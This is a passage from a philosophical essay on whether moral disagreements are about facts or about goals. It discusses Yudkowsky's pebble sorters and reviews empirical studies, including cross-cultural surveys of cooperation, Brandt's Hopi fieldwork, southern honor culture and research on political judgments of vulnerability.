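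Yudkowsky thinks the creatures do not disagree with humans about what is right. In his view, humans use "right" to refer to a large collection of things such as life, happiness and fairness, while the creatures care only about what is prime. One of them could learn English, agree that it is right to save a drowning child, and go back to its pebbles without having made any mistake. He still thinks saving the child really is right, and that it would be right even if everyone came to prefer pebbles.

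The main objection is that the creatures can say the same about us. They can truthfully say that humans are simply uninterested in which heaps are correct, not mistaken about it, and that a heap of 91 would be incorrect even if everyone came to like it. If each side is correct by its own word, it seems an accident that we have the word "right" and they don't. Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry but denies that it should trouble us. He argues that a person deciding whether to save a child is asking what is right, and has no reason to ask something else just because other creatures do. His position is consistent, but it gives no reason to think ours is the better question beyond the reasons humans already accept.

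Yudkowsky thinks human beings have enough in common that their moral disputes are mostly about one subject. If he is mistaken about some of them, and the fisher's deepest goal really differs from the warden's, then on his view the fisher, like the pebble sorters, is not wrong about what is right, which many people will find harder to accept about a neighbor than about an alien.

In the story, "correct" plays the same part in the creatures' decisions as "right" plays in ours, since nothing matters more to them, but it has no connection with anyone's well-being. In Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, the Twin Earthlings' moral words both guide decisions and are connected with well-being, so the example can't show which feature makes us think that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree. Hare would say that guiding action is enough for disagreement, so the creatures disagree with us. Foot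 thought that moral approval must have some connection with human good or harm, so she would say that the creatures have no moral views.

Suppose the creatures want to take 12 stones from a dam to turn an incorrect heap into a correct one, and removing the stones would flood a town. The creatures and the townspeople would be in serious conflict, and learning more about primes or floods would not end it. Stevenson would call this a disagreement in attitude, while Yudkowsky would say the two sides want different things. Both would be describing the same facts, so choosing between their descriptions is partly a choice about how to use the word "disagree."

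### A test for a live dispute

People can learn a good deal about their dispute without first deciding between these theories. They can agree on the facts, then assume a shared goal, and see whether they still disagree.

Suppose Tomas thinks the village should adopt its own fishing quota, and Ines thinks it should share one with the towns downstream. To set aside any disagreement about the facts, each says what they would conclude if the other's account of the lake were true. If Tomas would support sharing once he believed that the village's fishing harms the towns, they need evidence about the river.

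If Tomas and Ines still disagree, they can both suppose that only the village's welfare counts. On the village's figures, both should then favor the village quota, which scores 12 against 9. Next they can suppose that everyone's welfare counts equally, and both should favor sharing, by 14 to 8. If they agree both times, neither has made an error of logic, and their disagreement is about whose welfare the village should serve. The test does not show which of them is right about that, or whether a goal can be right at all.

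Tomas and Ines may still disagree even when they agree on the facts and the goal. One of them may have made a mistake in adding, or they may count different people as villagers. Tomas may also be relying on a principle that serves no goal, such as the right of the first settlers to decide who fishes. If they suspect they are only arguing about a word, they can stop using it and see whether they can still say what they disagree about, a method the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2011. They could give up "right" and "ought" and still find that one of them would vote to share the lake and the other would not.

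The test requires people to know their own goals and to be honest about them. Finlay thinks it is often very hard to tell whether a moral dispute comes from different goals or from different beliefs about what the same goal requires, because people rarely say what their goal is. They may not know what it is. Tomas might sincerely say that he cares about everyone equally, accept that sharing scores 14 and the village quota 8, and find that he still wants the village quota.

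## Evidence on what real moral disputes are about

Nobody has applied Tomas and Ines's test to a large sample of real disputes, so there is no reliable figure for how many moral disagreements are about goals. Bernard Gert thought that disputes about facts outnumber all others, but he relied on impressions. Anthropologists and psychologists have studied narrower questions, such as whether all societies praise the same conduct and whether political opponents worry about different victims.

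### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behavior. These include bravery and deference, because rivals can avoid a ruinous fight by displaying their strength and yielding to a stronger opponent. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven good.

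To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics in 60 societies, a sample designed to represent all regions of the world. A trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed in each society for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Two researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

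| Behavior | Passages treating it as good | Passages treating it as bad | Societies with at least one favorable passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

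Of the 962 observations, 961 (99.9 percent) were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other passages said that people in Chuuk valued respect for property.

The 99.9 percent is a share of passages, not of people or societies, and the readers used a generous standard, counting even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The third reader agreed with the first two on 87 percent of the initial decisions, though agreement was poor on dividing disputed goods. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. Their disagreements were only about whether a passage counted at all, never about whether it was favorable or unfavorable, so the near absence of condemnation is a fairly solid result. It counts against John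 Locke's 1690 claim that almost every moral principle is held in contempt by some society.

The categories are broad enough to hide some serious disagreements. "Returning favors and injuries" includes both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologize, so a society that required a man to avenge his brother and one that required him to accept an apology would both count as valuing it.

### Why praise for cooperation does not reveal a goal

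A woman who looks after her sick brother is cooperating, in the sense used by Curry and colleagues, but she probably does it for his sake. Her neighbors may praise her because they care about him too, or because they think sisters have a duty to their brothers. They could praise her for either reason without valuing cooperation for its own sake. Curry and colleagues' theory, like Kitcher's, is mainly about morality's function, and a practice can have a function that the people who follow it never think about.

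Curry and colleagues also make the stronger claim that people condemn a cooperative act only when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. If so, cooperation would be the standard people use to settle conflicts between their values, which would make it close to a final goal. But the study did not test this, because the passages seldom showed how people resolved such conflicts.

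The study also looked only for cooperative behavior, so it could not measure how much of morality is about something else. In a comment published with it, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere moralize about sex and the treatment of the dead. He wrote that when a man is caught having sex with a pig, it is hardly plausible that people are upset because he is a bad cooperator. Two other psychologists, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, gave the examples of the Indian prohibition on killing cows and bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides.

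Curry and colleagues replied that people may protect cows because they see them as family, as symbols of the group, as creatures they owe gratitude to, or as signs of wealth. Each of these explanations might be right, but a theory that can explain one taboo in four ways is hard to refute. The philosopher David Wong objected that moral ideals can include more than cooperation, since Confucians, for instance, admire a ritual partly for the performer's grace. Curry and colleagues replied that people do have other goals, but that these are not moral ones. That reply makes cooperation the goal of morality by definition, so a survey of ethnographies can't be evidence for the claim.

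The findings provide even less evidence about who should benefit. The researchers told readers to count favoring one's own group and going to war for it as cooperative, and defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least." A village that shared its lake with the towns downstream and one that robbed them could therefore both count as cooperative. The researchers found 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, nine of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group. This weakens the study's support for Klenk's explanation of moral disputes as arguments about how to cooperate.

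### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled a list of words associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness. A program calculated what share of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs came from each list. The shares differed only slightly between regions of the world, and between herders, farmers and hunter-gatherers. The program's estimates implied that most of the values were present in most societies, ranging from 90 percent of societies for group loyalty to 47 percent for fairness.

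These estimates are too high, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the program against paragraphs that people had already read, and it was right about 80 percent of the time. That figure is misleading because any given value is absent from most paragraphs. Of 2,436 paragraphs, 138 endorsed helping family. The program found 110 of these and wrongly flagged 469 others. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 94 percent of the time without finding any of the 138. The program also estimated that 58 percent of the original societies valued fairness, while human readers had found this value in 15 percent.

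The program also gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score, so it cannot distinguish praise from condemnation. The study therefore adds little to the earlier finding that people approve of cooperation. Alfano and colleagues recommend repeating the work with newer language models, which take a word's context into account.

The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. A passage about the Bedouin says that stealing an enemy's cattle is "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of." Alfano and colleagues interpret admiration for theft as a case of bravery outweighing respect for property. But the Bedouin passage is about an enemy's cattle, so it looks at least as much like a limit on whom the rule against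 theft protects.

### When people agree on the facts

Changing what people believe about the facts can change their moral judgments. In 1991 the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked children and young adults to judge acts such as spanking a child, and then to judge them again supposing different facts, for example that spanking did or did not help children learn. Many changed their judgments to fit. They kept their goal, presumably the child's good, and applied it to the new information. The experiment shows that factual assumptions can produce moral disagreement, but not how much real disagreement they produce.

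The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for moral disagreements that differences in factual belief could not explain. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he interviewed Hopi people in Arizona at length about their moral views. In his best-known example, Hopi children sometimes tied a bird to a string and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and adults did not object. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain, or that the birds would be rewarded after death. He found no such belief. If anything, the Hopi thought animals were more like people than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups differed in a basic moral attitude, which would be a disagreement about how much an animal's suffering counts.

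The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticized this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that an act gets part of its meaning from its setting, so an outsider can't be sure that he and the people he is studying are judging the same thing. Where Brandt saw cruelty, for example, a Hopi parent might have seen a child learning to look after a pet. Brandt could have asked more questions, but Moody-Adams doubted that they would ever be enough to rule this out.

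The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias replied that if she is right, it is also impossible to show that societies fundamentally agree, because that too requires knowing what their acts and words mean. This point applies to the study of 60 societies, whose readers worked only from short passages. A more modest criticism of Brandt is that one children's game is weak evidence about a whole people's attitude to animals, since white Americans who would have stopped the game often enjoyed hunting and rodeos.

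Later researchers have described the same events to people in different societies, which makes misunderstanding less likely. In 2016 the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues told 322 people in ten societies stories about harmful acts, some deliberate and some accidental. People in Los Angeles judged the deliberate acts much more harshly than the accidental ones, but in some small societies, including one in Fiji, intentions made far less difference. This could be a disagreement about a basic principle, or a factual one if people in Fiji doubt that anyone can know what another person intended.

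### Honor in the American South

Doris and Plakias thought that research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen gave them a better case than Brandt's. Nisbett and Cohen wanted to know why some kinds of violence were more common among white men in the American South than in the North. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult, but no more likely to approve of violence in general.

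Nisbett, Cohen and their colleagues also ran experiments at the University of Michigan in which a man working for them bumped into some white male students in a corridor and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 percent in southerners who had been insulted and 42 percent in southerners who had not. In northerners the rises were 33 and 39 percent. This shows that the insult upset the southerners more, but it doesn't show that they thought violence was justified, because a man can be furious about an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone.

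Another of their experiments came closer to measuring moral judgment. Employers around the country received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in public of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen cars. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern employers did, but not to the thief, so they were not simply more forgiving of criminals.

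Nisbett and Cohen traced the difference to the herders, many of them from Scotland, whose descendants settled much of the South. A thief can drive off a whole herd in one night, so a herder benefits from a reputation for violent revenge. Doris and Plakias tentatively concluded that the difference would probably persist under ideal conditions. Northern and southern employers had read the same letter, and ignorance of some fact did not seem to reasonably explain their different reactions.

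Critics have replied that most people in either region have never examined their views about honor systematically, and that this is itself a shortcoming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the evidence does not show that the difference would survive a competent search for reflective equilibrium. A southerner who approved of revenge for an insult might find that this view conflicted with his other convictions, but a northerner might find the same about his own view.

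Nisbett and Cohen's explanation suggests a factual disagreement. If a southerner believes that a man who ignores an insult will soon suffer something worse, he may want only what the northerner wants, for people to be safe. Researchers could ask whether he would still approve of hitting back if it deterred nobody. If he would, the disagreement is more likely to be about goals or basic principles. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) rejects the deterrence explanation and argues that codes of honor regulate competition for prestige. On that account, northerners and southerners may disagree about what is worth having as well as how to keep it.

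Self-interest can also divide people who have the same facts. Smith and Kurzban, in their comment on Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then decided how to divide their joint earnings. Both knew who had done what, but the harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other thought an equal split was fairer. It is much more likely that each adopted the principle that paid better than that they had different principles of fairness all along. Philosophers who think disagreement disappears under ideal conditions would want to remove that bias before drawing any conclusion about goals.

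### How wide is the circle?

The most direct measure of who people think deserves moral concern is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016. It lists 30 people, animals and other things, including a family member, a murderer, a chicken and a tree. Respondents place each one in an inner circle of moral concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0), so totals can range from 0 to 90. A later study of 36 countries found that people who trusted others less tended to have smaller moral circles.

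A respondent may give the chicken a low score because they think its pain doesn't matter, which is a view about the goal of morality, or because they think chickens hardly feel pain, which is a factual belief. The scale doesn't distinguish these reasons. It also doesn't separate the question of who counts from that of who has a special claim on the respondent, as their own children might.

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue that people of all political views judge acts by how much the acts seem to harm a victim, and that political opponents disagree because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Supporters of moral foundations theory, associated with Jonathan Haidt, think instead that liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity. Many political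 disputes are about goals if Haidt is right, but many may be about facts if Womick and Kubin are right.

They carried out 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants in total, according to Manne (2026), in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes the main ones, which include these:

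| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Judged six political scenarios, such as students burning an American flag, and rated how vulnerable the targets were | Ratings of vulnerability predicted moral judgments better than political orientation did |
| 932 | Rated the environment, marginalized groups, powerful people and the divine | Liberals gave the first two higher ratings than conservatives did, and conservatives gave the last two higher ratings than liberals did |
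| 1,832 religious Americans | Gave the same ratings | The pattern was the same |
| 484 | Stated their positions on eight political issues | Ratings of vulnerability helped predict these positions even after taking moral foundations into account |
| 186 | Chose which charities would receive real money | People tended to choose charities for groups they had rated as vulnerable |
| 506 | Read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person; some then wrote about how one of the two might be vulnerable | Writing about the executive made the refusal seem less wrong, and writing about the homeless person made it seem worse |

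Manne reports that conservatives see all these groups as equally vulnerable, but this seems exaggerated. Dolan quotes Jake Womick, who helped lead the research, as saying that people at both political extremes rank the groups in the same order. Both think immigrants are more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but the gap is much larger for those on the far left.

Some of these differences are factual. Two people who disagree about how often people attack immigrants or police officers could look it up. But a flag has no welfare, and no statistic can show how vulnerable it is, so someone who gives it a high rating is probably saying that people ought to protect it. Participants also rated how easily each target could suffer "mistreatment" or "victimization," and both words imply that someone has done wrong. To that extent, a rating of vulnerability is already a moral judgment,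 so it is unsurprising that it predicts other moral judgments.

An earlier version of the research, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, treats harm as something people perceive intuitively rather than something objectively present or absent. This helps the theory explain why some people condemn burning a flag, since they can perceive harm where others see none. But if perceived harm need not be harm to anyone's welfare, people who all condemn "harm" may still have very different goals.

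The experiment with the executive is better evidence, because it shows that thinking about someone's vulnerability can change a moral judgment. But writing about a person's troubles may arouse sympathy without changing any belief about the facts. A cleaner test would be to give liberals and conservatives the same figures on how often various groups come to harm and see whether their moral judgments moved closer together.

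Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, another of the researchers, concludes that the two sides' values "aren't that different to begin with." The studies do not establish this, because the fisher with the biggest boat could agree with the lake warden that herons are extremely vulnerable and still not care what happens to them. The participants also all lived in the United States, so the results may not hold for political disputes elsewhere.

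### The missing ideal conditions

None of these researchers gave people full information, removed their biases and waited for them to finish thinking, so they could not show whether any disagreement was radical. Some philosophers, including Brian Leiter, look instead at disagreements among moral philosophers, who have more training and spend more time on the arguments than almost anyone else. Utilitarians and followers of Kant know one another's best arguments and still disagree about what makes an act right. This is some evidence that reflection does not remove every disagreement about goals, but professional philosophers are an unusual group, with careers and reputations tied to their views.

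A more ambitious experiment would face a problem that more time and money could not solve. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Many regard emotion as a distortion, while others think it helps people notice what matters, as Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim did. To test whether southerners would still approve of avenging an insult under ideal conditions, researchers would have to decide whether to let the southerners' anger cool first. Someone who believes in honor might object that a man who no longer feels the insult cannot judge it properly.
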